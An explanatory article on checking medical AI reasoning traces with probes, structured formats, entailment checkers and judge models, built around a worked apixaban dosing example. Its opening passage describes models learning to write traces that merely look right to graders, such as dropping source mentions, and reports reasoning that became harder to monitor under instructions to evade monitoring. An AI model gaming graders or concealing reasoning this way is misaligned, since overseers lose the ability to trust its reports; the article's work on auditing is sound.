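Even a hospital that can read raw traces can't assume they will stay as informative as they are now, because training can change what models write. Developers reward good outputs, usually with automated graders. If the grader also reads the trace, the model can earn a reward by writing a trace that looks right. For example, if the grader penalizes traces that cite outdated values, the model might learn to check dates, or it might learn to stop mentioning where a value came from, which would also avoid the penalty.

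OpenAI says it hides the reasoning trace from automated graders during training, so that rewards depend only on the output. This removes direct pressure on the trace, but some indirect pressure probably remains, because the same network writes both the trace and the answer, and patterns it learns in one can carry over to the other.

A model can also do part of the work without writing anything, which leaves an auditor no text to check for that part. It passes each token through many layers of computation, and those layers are enough to solve easy problems, such as whether 82 is more than 80. GPT-4o, which does not reason before replying, scored higher on the clinical text tasks when it answered directly than when it wrote out steps.

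In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor, mostly in tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Nobody in a hospital gives the model that instruction, so the more likely problem there is that the trace skips steps that are easy for the model, and those steps can still be wrong.

### Linear probes

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also examine its activations. As the model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a vector. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 entries. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns one such vector into a probability, for instance the probability that the statement the model has just written is false:

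p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In this formula, h is the vector from a chosen layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The term w · h is the sum of each entry of h multiplied by its matching weight. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88. To build the probe, a developer collects statements labelled true or false, runs them through the model, records h for each one, and fits w and b to the labels without changing the model.

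The probe adds little latency because the model has already computed h. The extra work is about 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for the model itself. The probe can also produce a score after every token, so software could flag a statement while the model is still writing the answer. A judge model, by contrast, has to read the statement and generate a verdict.

The score comes with no explanation, so it doesn't show which fact is wrong or what the correct value would be. The probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples, which may be something other than truth, such as rare drug names or unusual phrasing. A probe fitted to examination questions may also fail on hospital notes.

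The activations can't contain information that the model never received. If the apixaban prompt held only the old note, nothing inside the model could show that the patient has since lost 10 kg, and a probe would be unlikely to flag a weight that the model copied correctly. If the model leaves out the weight criterion, there is no false statement to score. Probes are better suited to detecting invented facts and false medical claims.

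False alarms are a problem even for a fairly accurate probe. Suppose 2 of every 100 statements are false, and the probe catches 80% of the false ones and flags 5% of the true ones. On average it will flag 1.6 false statements and 4.9 true ones, so about three out of four alarms will be mistaken. A hospital should measure these rates on its own notes before it shows any alarm to a clinician.

### A medical study of errors and activations

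*Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) combined a reading of traces with a different way of using activations. The study started with the 1,273 test questions of MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing examination. OpenAI's o1 got 63 wrong, an accuracy of 95%.

The researchers traced each of the 63 questions that o1 appeared to get wrong to its original question bank. In 14 cases, MedQA had lost a figure that the question needed. In 12 more, the question was ambiguous and the question bank had since corrected it. One of these described an infant with a heart murmur, and the corrected version added muscle spasms when the nurse took the blood pressure, which suggested a particular chromosome deletion. So 26 of the 63 apparent errors (41%) were at least partly due to faulty questions.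 Neither o1 nor the smaller o3-mini mentioned a problem with any of the 26, and GPT-5.2 Pro did so for six. The number of faulty questions is probably higher, because the researchers didn't check the 1,210 that o1 answered correctly.

The researchers sorted the remaining 37 failures into four categories. They then gave the same 37 questions to three other models and classified their errors the same way.

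| Error category | o1 | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information synthesis: giving findings the wrong weight | 11 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Therapeutic decisions: guidelines, risks, drug mechanisms, closing too early | 11 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Diagnostic reasoning: disease mechanisms, order of tests | 9 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Foundational principles: ethics, statistics | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 37 | 22 | 19 | 23 |

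The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers chose questions that o1 had answered incorrectly. It does show how much the kind of error depends on the kind of test. Only one of o1's 37 errors was premature closure, which was among the most common errors in the blood-cancer cases that models had to investigate for themselves. An examination question supplies the evidence and lists the possible answers, so a model has less opportunity to stop looking too soon. The taxonomy also has no category for invented or outdated patient data. Like other lists drawn from wrong answers, it misses faulty reasoning that led to correct answers.

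Liu and colleagues prompted models that don't output their reasoning for a step-by-step account. OpenAI doesn't release the raw traces of its hosted models, so the texts from o1 and o3-mini were presumably explanations written on request, while DeepSeek-R1 could supply a raw trace. Average length ranged from 1,319 characters for o3-mini to 11,055 for R1. The researchers attribute R1's repeated reassessment of a problem to a completely distinct "cognitive architecture". A simpler explanation is that they compared a raw trace with polished explanations.

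For the second part of the study, they trained a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. In its common form it computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂

where h is the original vector, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is called a feature. A single entry of h often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers hope that each feature responds to only one, so that a person can label it by reading the text that activates it.

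Liu and colleagues used a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, derived from DeepSeek-R1, because they needed to read its activations. They looked for features that became active around words typical of reasoning, reviewed the top 15 by hand, and grouped them by apparent function. They then steered the model by adding a constant to selected features while it generated text, which pushes the output towards what those features represent.

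Moderate steering raised accuracy on MedQA from 56.8% to 59.7%, and on questions about research abstracts from 70.8% to 73.9%. A smaller gain on Indian entrance-exam questions was not statistically significant. Doubling the strength did not clearly improve accuracy further, but it lengthened the average MedQA trace from 1,886 to 2,912 tokens. The number of false or unsupported claims per trace hardly changed on two of the three question sets and rose slightly on the third at moderate strength.

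These are small gains in a weak model. The researchers did not steer randomly chosen features for comparison, so the gains may have little to do with reasoning. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown that steering a group of features corrects the type of error the group seems to match. The features are specific to this model, and a hospital using a closed model could not apply them.

An auditor would want to read a model's features without steering them, because steering changes the model's behaviour. One group of features that Liu and colleagues identified seemed to be involved in applying formal criteria, such as those for classifying fluid around the lungs. If features like these stayed inactive while a model worked out an apixaban dose, that might be a sign that it had skipped a criterion. Liu and colleagues did not test whether inactive features predict such errors.

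## Turning a trace into statements a program can check

A program can check a paragraph of reasoning against a patient's record only if the paragraph is split into separate statements, each with a subject, a value and ideally a date. Researchers already extract such statements from doctors' notes, and their results show which parts of the extraction are hard.

### Grading doctors' notes

When a patient enters hospital, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) writes an admission note that should list the possible diagnoses and explain the choice between them. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025) tried to automate feedback on these notes at New York University (NYU) and the University of Cincinnati. They built their models on 1,150 notes from 2020 and 2021 and tested them on 247 notes from 2023. Clinicians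 used two parts of an existing rubric to score each note from 0 to 2 on whether it ranked specific diagnoses and on how well it explained the reasoning.

In the older NYU notes, the raters also marked five kinds of phrase: diagnoses, broad categories such as "cardiac", words that rank diagnoses, patient data, and linking terms. The researchers trained a small language-processing model to find these phrases, then used a rule to score each note's list of diagnoses. A note got 0 if it had fewer than two distinct diagnoses, 1 if it had at least two, and 2 if it also had ranking words. They compared this method with two language models trained on clinical text, NYUTron (110 million parameters) and GatorTron (345 million), both very small by current standards.

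At Cincinnati the simple rule worked best. On the 2023 notes its F1 scores were 0.80, 0.74 and 0.80 for the three grades. F1 combines precision P (the share of the program's labels that are right) and recall R (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

NYUTron did better at NYU. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random note with a given grade above a random note without it, was 0.87 for grade 0 and 0.89 for grade 2. For grade 1, its AUROC had been only 0.57 on the older notes (chance is 0.5), so the researchers assigned grade 1 to any note that the other two classifiers labeled neither 0 nor 2.

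Grading the explanation was harder. The researchers tried to predict the grade from the extracted phrases and gave up. The language models could only separate the top grade from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.85 at NYU and 0.75 at Cincinnati. A program can count diagnoses, but the quality of an explanation depends on whether the data support the diagnosis. A note can contain phrases about both without any sound connection between them.

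The phrase extraction was also mediocre, with an F1 of 0.68 for diagnoses. The rule still worked because it needs only two diagnoses, so missing a third doesn't change the result. A dosing rule that depends on three exact values needs all three to be extracted correctly. Schaye and colleagues consider their accuracy sufficient for feedback to trainees, but would require higher accuracy for decisions about patients.

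A note also records only part of the writer's thinking. A resident may rule out a blood clot in the lung without writing it down, and the resulting low score reflects the writing more than the thinking. Reasoning traces have the same limit, since a model can use a finding that it never mentions.

### From sentence to claim

Suppose that the model in the apixaban case wrote this trace on 5 October 2026, and that it took the weight from a note dated 12 March 2024:

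> The patient is 82 and has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation. They weigh 68 kg, have a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL, and take no interacting medications. They meet the age criterion for dose reduction but not the weight or creatinine criterion. That is one of three, so the dose is apixaban 5 mg twice daily.

The program first splits the trace into steps, but full stops don't reliably mark where a step ends in clinical shorthand. If it splits after "Wt.", the number 68 loses its label, and the program misses the error because it has no weight to check. If it splits at the decimal point in "1.1", it gets a creatinine of 1, which doesn't match the laboratory result and triggers a false alarm. Layout also matters, and Schaye and colleagues needed different methods at their two hospitals to isolate the relevant part of a note.

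Next, the program breaks each step into single claims. "Meets age criterion but not weight or Cr" contains three, and a program that treats them as one may accept all three on evidence about age alone. Traces also contain possibilities that the model considered and dropped. *Closing Reasoning Gaps in Clinical Agents with Differential Reasoning Learning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace about an 84-year-old man who couldn't pass urine and whose doctors planned to send him home. The model wrote that they might admit him if complications appeared. The automated assessment listed "admit" among the invented items that contradicted the case, apparently because it had treated the hypothetical as a claim.

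Abbreviations can also be ambiguous. If the trace had included "no MS", the letters could stand for multiple sclerosis or for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Moderate or severe mitral stenosis would mean that the patient's atrial fibrillation is not "nonvalvular", and the dosing rule would not apply. A program that misread "MS" as multiple sclerosis would not check the record for mitral stenosis, and if the patient did have multiple sclerosis, it would also raise a false alarm.

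The program needs at least three values to record whether a finding is negated. *MedEinst* (2026), a test of diagnostic reasoning, separates findings that the text affirms, findings it denies and findings it doesn't mention. If the program drops the "no" from "no interacting meds", it will look for a drug that the patient doesn't take and raise a false alarm. If it treats unmentioned findings as denied, it will record that other drugs were ruled out when the trace never mentioned them.

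The apixaban error depends on dates. *CDEG* (2026), a method for training diagnostic agents, turns each observation into an "evidence atom" that records whether the finding is present, when it applied and which way a number is moving. Liu and colleagues' format has fields for a value, its presence or absence and a supporting quotation, but none for a date. A program using that format will match "weight 68 kg" to the old note and miss the error. A program that treats every statement as current will wrongly flag the true statement "weighed 68 kg in 2024".

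The program then maps each term to a clinical code, so that "Eliquis" and "apixaban" count as the same drug. *CDEG* uses the Unified Medical Language System, a US government collection that links terms from many medical vocabularies. If the program codes "Cr 1.1" as creatinine clearance, a different measure of kidney function, it will report a mismatch where none exists. Codes that are too broad cause it to miss real mismatches. If it codes "atrial fibrillation" as "arrhythmia", it will accept a record of some other rhythm disorder as support.

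Finally, the program links each claim to a passage in the record. It has to retrieve the latest weight as well as the closest match, because the closest match to "68 kg" is the old note that the model copied the number from. It also has to convert units, or it will raise a false alarm when the trace gives 58 kg and the chart stores 128 lb.

If all these steps work, the trace becomes a table.

| | Claim | Rests on | Date of the evidence |
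|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation | Problem list | 5 October 2026 |
| 2 | She is 82 | Date of birth | 5 October 2026 |
| 3 | She weighs 68 kg | Old clinic note | 12 March 2024 |
| 4 | Her serum creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL | Laboratory result | 5 October 2026 |
| 5 | She takes no interacting drug | Medication list | 5 October 2026 |
| 6 | She meets the age criterion | Claim 2 and the label | |
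| 7 | She does not meet the weight criterion | Claim 3 and the label | |
| 8 | She does not meet the creatinine criterion | Claim 4 and the label | |
| 9 | She meets one criterion | Claims 6, 7 and 8 | |
| 10 | The dose is 5 mg twice daily | Claims 1, 5 and 9 and the label | |

The trace gave no date for the weight, so the program found the date in the linking step. Whether the patient weighs 68 kg today must be checked separately, but the table already shows that if claim 3 fails, claims 7, 9 and 10 lose their support. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes how an error passes to every later step that uses it. Several lines of reasoning meet at claim 9, and the paper adds that a single wrong link at such a point can corrupt the answer.

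### Do two extractions agree?

Current language models can do most of this work in one pass. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) used GPT-5.4 to convert 750 diagnostic traces, produced by five models on 50 published teaching cases, into graphs. The nodes of each graph are items such as findings and diagnoses, and the edges mark relations between them, such as "supports" or "argues against". Patel, a physician, checked 30 graphs against the original text and judged 98.4% of the edges correct. The graphs also captured 94.8% of the relationships he found in the traces. These results are strong, but they come from one reader. GPT-5.4 had also been given the correct diagnosis, though removing it changed the graphs little.

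Repeated extractions agreed less well. Patel measured similarity from 0 to 1, using both the graphs' shape and their node labels. When GPT-5.4 processed the same ten traces twice, the average similarity was 0.825. When Claude Opus 4.7 processed 20 of the traces, its graphs had a similarity of 0.593 to GPT-5.4's. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels still scored 0.466, so much of the agreement comes from shape. On content alone, the scores were 0.43 when the same model extracted both graphs and 0.125 when different models did.

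The content score largely counts exact matches between labels, so "weight 68 kg" and "body weight of 68 kilograms" would count as different. Different wording probably explains much of the gap, given how few errors Patel found by hand. An audit that compares extracted labels directly would therefore report false differences. It should compare coded terms and values instead, and use one fixed version of one extractor.

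### Traces that models write in a checkable form

A model can also write its reasoning in a regular form from the start. Leng, Cohen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025). The model first outlines a program, naming the kinds of step it will use without specifying how they work. Then it writes a trace in which every step has a name, an input and an output. The trace looks like a log from a Python program, but the model generates each output as text instead of running code, so the outputs can be wrong.

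In a simplified version of this format, the apixaban trace would look like this:

```
analyze_input(case)     -> rules: age >= 80; weight <= 60 kg; creatinine >= 1.5
get_data("age")         -> 82
evaluate_rule("age")    -> met
get_data("weight")      -> 68 kg
evaluate_rule("weight") -> not met
get_data("creatinine")  -> 1.1
evaluate_rule("creatinine") -> not met
sum_rules()             -> 1
```

Leng and colleagues trained the model on example traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then with rewards for correct answers in the right format. Their main test was a cleaned-up version of MedCalcBench, a set of medical calculations in which the model takes values from a patient note and applies the formula or scoring rules in its prompt. On rule-based tasks the model got 43.2% right, compared with 38.4% for the same base model trained to write ordinary steps and 38.7% for Claude 3.5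 Sonnet prompted to use the format. On formula tasks the three scored 83.6%, 75.9% and 65.1%, respectively. Across all ten test sets, the format made little difference to accuracy, with 59.9% for the structured version and 59.1% for the ordinary one. However, the model still got most of the rule-based tasks wrong, and those most resemble the apixaban case.

A structured audit is a query on such a trace. Software turns the steps into rows of a table, and the query tests a condition that every sound trace should meet. One query counts the rules in the model's list and checks that it evaluated each of them. The researchers wrote these queries by hand. Some of their results were:

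| Audit | Traces that failed | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data lookup per rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| One evaluation per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rule results add up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Arithmetic is exact (formula tasks) | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

Wrong totals were the most common error in the rule-based tasks, followed by skipped rules. Accuracy roughly halved when a trace failed one of those audits, but passing was much weaker evidence that the answer was right. By the table's figures, about 11 in every 100 traces failed the "one evaluation per rule" audit and had a wrong answer, while about 46 passed it and had a wrong answer. The arithmetic audit was useless for flagging wrong answers because it required exact equality, while the scoring accepted answers within a tolerance.

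On the apixaban trace, the query finds three rules and three evaluations, so the trace passes with the wrong dose. The query would catch a trace that listed all three rules but didn't evaluate the weight, but not one that also left weight off the list, because two rules and two evaluations match. A hospital should therefore take the number of rules from the drug label. To catch the old weight, it would need a different query that compares the date of the weight in the trace with the date of the latest weight in the record, which works only if the format has a place for dates. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that their audits usually miss a step that is present but carried out incorrectly.

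They also tested typicality audits, which don't need handwritten rules. These reduce a trace to the sequence of its step names and estimate how probable that sequence is, given the other traces for the same task. In one version, each step depends only on the one before:

P(s₁, …, sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

The audit then sorts the traces by probability. The least probable third fail, the most probable third pass, and the rest get no verdict. With this version, accuracy on formulas was 72% in the least probable third and 95% in the most probable. For rules, it was 32% and 57%. A simpler version that ignores the order of the steps did about as well, so the verdict seems to depend mainly on which steps appear and how often. Longer sequences also tend to have lower probabilities, so some traces may look unusual only because the calculation has more rules.

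Unusual reasoning isn't always wrong. When the researchers applied typicality audits to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the rule-based tasks, the most typical traces were less accurate than the least typical ones (33% against 47% in one version), though the difference was not statistically significant. The apixaban trace would presumably pass such an audit, because its sequence of steps is ordinary. Flagging traces also did little to improve accuracy, which rose from 44.2% to 46.8% at best when the researchers generated extra answers for the less typical traces and took a majority vote.

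### Comparing a trace with a reference

An auditor can count rules only where someone has written them down. For a diagnosis or a discharge decision, the auditor can instead compare the trace with a reference account of the same case. Liu and colleagues at Weill Cornell Medicine, Carnegie Mellon and Indiana University call their version Differential Reasoning Learning (DRL). A language model converts both the trace and the reference into graphs of facts, hypotheses, actions and a final answer. The reference can be a physician's explanation, a guideline or the output of a stronger model.

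The comparison is based on graph edit distance, the lowest total cost of the changes that would turn one graph into the other. DRL reports it as three totals:

D = (Σ c(v_miss), Σ c(v_halluc), Σ c(e_diff))

Here v_miss stands for nodes that only the reference contains, v_halluc for unsupported or irrelevant nodes that the model added, and e_diff for wrong or missing connections. The function c gives the penalty for each. An error in a fact has a weight of 1, in a hypothesis 1.5 and in an action 2. In TechTarget's *How a clinical-reasoning framework can help improve smaller AI models' performance*, co-author Ramayya Krishnan describes the errors as omissions and commissions. If the label served as the reference in the apixaban case, a trace that never mentioned the patient's weight would have a missing node, which a program could count as an omission.

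In the published prompt, however, a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimates the distance instead of an algorithm calculating it. The judge estimates three penalties between 0 and 1 and adds them up. It receives the facts, hypotheses and actions from both graphs but not the edges, so it is unclear how it could reliably find a wrong connection. The prompt also includes whether the model's answer was correct and requires a score above 0.8 for any wrong answer, although the main text describes correctness as only a sanity check. The score therefore partly measures whether the answer is right, which nobody yet knows during care.

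DRL was designed to improve models. It turns each discrepancy into a written instruction, such as a reminder to ask whether an elderly patient who has fallen lives alone, and adds the most relevant instructions to the prompt for later cases. Liu and colleagues tested this on past emergency visits, where the model had to predict whether the patient would return and be admitted within nine days. Accuracy for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, rose from 57.0% to 81.3% on this task, but by only 2 points on two sets of examination questions. Putting only example cases in the prompt raised accuracy on the emergency visits to 77.8%, so most of the gain may come from seeing similar cases and not from the graphs.

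These figures also don't measure how accurately DRL finds reasoning errors. Three clinicians reviewed some of its assessments and mostly agreed with them, but one assessment faulted the model for failing to predict an outcome that the model had predicted correctly.

An auditor can also use a graph to divide the work between checkers. In TRUST, Huang and colleagues break a trace into five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations, and record how the pieces depend on each other. Each piece goes to a program, a language model or a person, depending on its type and difficulty. In the apixaban case, a program could check that 68 is more than 60, and a person could consider whether the patient should take an anticoagulant.

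TRUST shows each checker only part of the trace, partly to protect the model developer's secrets. The comparison of 68 with 60 is correct on its own, so the program would pass it unless it also received the patient's record. Huang and colleagues assume in their mathematical analysis that programs make no errors. This assumption is reasonable for arithmetic, but not for the extraction steps before it.

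### What a format can hide

The main advantage of a fixed format is that a program can count omissions almost instantly and in the same way for every patient. But a model can follow the format perfectly and still reason badly. When Leng and colleagues prompted a small Qwen model to use their format, it failed the "one evaluation per rule" audit in only 1.6% of rule-based traces, compared with 15.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet Qwen was less accurate, at 31.1% against 38.7%, so ranking the two models by audit failures would have put the worse one first. Qwen wrote the required steps in the required order but made mistakes within them.

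The extractor's rules can also remove evidence. Patel's instructions required every node to have at least one edge, so the extractor could not record a finding that the model mentioned but never used. An auditor would want to know about such a finding, because the model may have been wrong to ignore it.

Another risk is that a statement is put in the wrong category. In the case of the 84-year-old man, his discharge was classified as an action instead of a fact, and DRL's assessment attributed the error to the model. The model had written ordinary prose and classified nothing, so the mistake probably came from the extractor. DRL still turned it into an instruction for the model to sort its statements more carefully.

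With a closed model, a hospital can require the form only in the visible reply, and the model may fill it in to fit a dose it has already chosen. A program can still recalculate the dose from the values on the form. But a diagnosis rarely follows from a list of values, so a reviewer needs to see the extracted claims next to the model's original wording, including any doubts and abandoned ideas that had no place in the form.

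## Checking each statement against the record and medical knowledge

The apixaban trace is now a table of ten claims, and no single checker suits all of them. A program can calculate the patient's age from her date of birth, but it needs the drug label for the cutoff of 80 and her notes to confirm that her atrial fibrillation is nonvalvular. Rules and calculators check the arithmetic and dates. Entailment checkers compare a claim with passages from the record, and retrieval finds the relevant part of a guideline or label. Judge models assess the claims that can't be reduced to a comparison.

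### Rules and calculators

A fixed rule is ordinary code, so it gives the same result every time and a reviewer can see how it reached that result. It suits ages, unit conversions, score totals, dose thresholds and dates, which language models still get wrong. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* describes a test in which a model wrote 25 summaries in German and got the patient's age wrong in a third of them, although the dates of birth and discharge were enough to calculate it. The proposed remedy was to calculate the age in code and give the model the result.

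For apixaban, the calculator counts the criteria that the patient meets:

m = [age ≥ 80] + [weight ≤ 60 kg] + [creatinine ≥ 1.5 mg/dL]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, and the lower dose applies if m is at least 2. With the values in the trace, m is 1 and the calculator gives the same dose as the model, but with the latest values in the record, m is 2 and that dose is wrong. An audit should therefore calculate from the record and use the trace's values only for comparison.

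Someone has to write and maintain every rule, and a rule works only where the record stores the value with a unit and a date. If a weight is mistyped, the rule uses the wrong number in its calculation. If the chart holds no recent weight, the rule should report that it can't check the claim, because using the old value would repeat the model's mistake.

### Comparing claims with the patient's notes

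Many claims rest on free text. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. "Weight today 58 kg" entails that the patient weighs less than 60 kg and contradicts the claim that she weighs 68 kg, but it does not show whether she has lost weight.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan et al., 2025) tested a checker of this kind on real hospital records. The system splits both the text under review and the patient's notes into short statements. For each statement in the text, it retrieves up to 50 relevant statements from the notes, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, decides whether they support it, don't support it or don't address it. The researchers ran the system on two accounts of each of 100 patients' hospital stays, one written by a doctor and one by the language model. Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 statements in these accounts,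 which took 1,618 hours in total.

On the model-written accounts, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of the claims and 84.7% of the sentences. The researchers suggest that VeriFact therefore exceeds the average clinician, but the comparison favours the software. A consensus is less affected by individual mistakes, so a single clinician would probably also agree with it more often than with one colleague. The notes also supported most of the statements, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored well too.

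The clinicians agreed much less often on the claims an audit is meant to find. When at least one of them marked an individual claim in the model-written text as unsupported, they agreed only 34.0% of the time. Selecting claims this way lowers the figure by design, but it still means that the correct label for a suspect claim is often uncertain.

VeriFact also did worse on the doctors' accounts, with 79.2% agreement on single claims even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. Doctors use bedside conversations and outside records that the software never receives. The same problem will arise during care when a clinician tells the model something that isn't yet in the chart, so the checker should report such a claim as "not in the record" rather than false.

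The system would probably accept the old weight, for several reasons. It treats everything in the record as true, including outdated entries. It did about equally well whether the retrieved statements came with absolute times or with relevance scores, so the researchers infer that the judge made little use of dates. It also agreed with clinicians more often when it searched the whole record than when it searched only the current admission, and a wider search is more likely to return a weight from 2024.

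The protocol for human reviewers in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* handles time more explicitly. Reviewers first confirm each value that a model's explanation cites, then check that the clinical description fits the notes, and finally look for made-up details. If the explanation mentions "frequent prior visits", reviewers look for several emergency visits in the preceding two months. Software could do the same by giving each kind of claim a time window.

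### Guidelines and drug labels

The patient's record can't show whether 60 kg is the right cutoff, so the checker has to retrieve a passage from the label and test the claim against it. It may retrieve an outdated version or the wrong section, such as the one on treating an existing clot. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) guards against these errors in its Chinese-language test set by linking every criterion that states a medical claim to a specific version of a source and the exact passage. An audit needs the same link so that a reviewer can see which rule a claim broke.

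A model that can recite a rule often fails to apply it to a patient, and a judge model may have the same weakness. The ten models in that study each answered at least 97.5% of the guideline questions correctly. When they received real laboratory reports without being told the clinical problem, they averaged, on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.770 for picking out the relevant information, 0.392 for calculations, 0.366 for applying evidence and 0.165 for matching the case to the right evidence. The last score is low partly because a model had to name its source to earn the points.

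Retrieval can also supply examples instead of rules. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on finding errors in clinical text. Adding retrieved examples to the prompt helped the models find more errors and raise fewer false alarms.

Departing from a guideline can be a sound response to a particular patient, or it can cause avoidable harm. The Stanford project *Guideline-Grounded Clinical Reasoning* is studying when each is the case. Until software can distinguish the two, a mismatch with a guideline should be referred to a reviewer, not automatically marked as a failure.

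### Judge models and MedThink-Bench

These checks can't settle some claims, such as the claim that the benefit of an anticoagulant outweighs this patient's risk of bleeding. A judge model can grade such claims, but its agreement with experts depends heavily on whether it has a good answer to compare the claims with.

In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested how closely judge models' grading of medical reasoning matches experts' grading. They used MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions in ten areas of medicine, for which experts wrote out the reasoning step by step. Twelve models answered the questions with written reasoning, which experts and judge models graded separately. When GPT-4o-mini received the experts' reasoning as a reference, its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87,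 depending on the model it was grading. Without the reference, the correlation was 0.01 to 0.27.

The judge without a reference also scored every model far too high, between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Its ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the experts' ranking (Kendall's tau was 0.06, compared with 0.88 with the reference, where 1 means identical rankings). Small judges scored too high even with the reference. Three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters gave one model's reasoning 0.70 to 0.89, while larger judges gave it about 0.52 to 0.55.

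During care, there is no expert reasoning for the current patient, so the weaker correlation is a more realistic guide to how well a judge performs alone. A hospital can narrow the gap by giving the judge the relevant label or guideline, or a checklist that clinicians wrote in advance for that kind of decision. Zhou and colleagues didn't test these substitutes for expert reasoning. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the judge will catch a particular wrong step.

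Zhao and colleagues tested their grader on individual criteria, which is closer to what an audit does. On 1,296 judgments about whether a response met a criterion, the grader scored a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts) of 0.930 against the majority verdict of three physicians. Individual physicians averaged 0.904 against a reference based on their colleagues' verdicts. The grader scored lowest, at 0.848, on whether a response had applied evidence correctly, and the physicians also agreed least with each other on this question. All the graded responses came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the result may not hold for other models.

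Judges are also poor at assessing omissions. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which five open-weight judges graded answers to patients' questions. On average, the judges matched the clinicians' label 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but only 68.2% of the time on whether it left something out. One judge's rate on omissions was 13%.

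*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* makes omissions easier to catch. Clinicians list the key facts a discharge summary must contain, and a panel of language models votes on whether each fact is there. The panel agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert.

### Running the apixaban claims through the checkers

Most of the ten claims pass their checks. A calculator confirms that the patient is 82, and a rule matches her creatinine to today's result. An entailment checker finds nonvalvular atrial fibrillation in the problem list. The claim that she takes no interacting drug needs more care, because a search that finds no such drug may have missed one, so the program should compare the complete medication list with a table of known interactions.

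The claim that she weighs 68 kg has a different result depending on the check.

| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator using the trace's values | 68 kg with the 60 kg cutoff | Pass |
| Entailment, closest passage only | The claim with the 2024 note | Pass |
| Entailment, several dated passages | The claim with both weights | Depends on whether the checker uses the dates |
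| Retrieval from the label | The criteria and cutoffs with the label | Pass |
| Judge model without the record | The claim with general medical knowledge | Probably pass |
| Rule that fetches the latest weight | 68 kg with 58 kg | Fail |

Only the rule that fetches the latest weight reliably catches the error. It is also the simplest, needing only a database query and a subtraction, with a small tolerance so that a change of a few hundred grams doesn't raise an alarm. The program can then put 58 kg into the dose formula and report that the dose should be 2.5 mg. Recalculating the dose distinguishes harmful mismatches from the many harmless ones. If the old weight had been 72 kg and the new one 68 kg, the trace would be out of date but the dose would still be right.

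### The evidence-budget test

A checker can also assess whether the cited evidence is strong enough to justify the model's stated confidence. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this as part of its work on procedural hallucinations, in which a model has the right value in its context but reports a different one.

The model first writes a trace in which each claim cites numbered passages and can state a confidence c. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the claim follows from the full context, called p₁. Software then replaces the text of the cited passages with a placeholder, leaves everything else in place, and asks the verifier again. This second probability is p₀. The test measures the distance between two probabilities a and b in bits:

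D(a‖b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The distance D(a‖b) is zero when a and b are equal and grows as they move apart. The required evidence is D(c‖p₀), and the observed evidence is D(p₁‖p₀). If the observed evidence is less than the required evidence, the claim is under budget, meaning that the passages don't justify the stated confidence.

Suppose a model states a claim with a confidence of 0.9. The verifier gives the claim a probability of 0.5 without the cited passage and 0.7 with it.

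Required: 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits

Observed: 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.5) = 0.340 − 0.221 = 0.12 bits

The passage supplies less than a quarter of the required evidence, so the test flags the claim.

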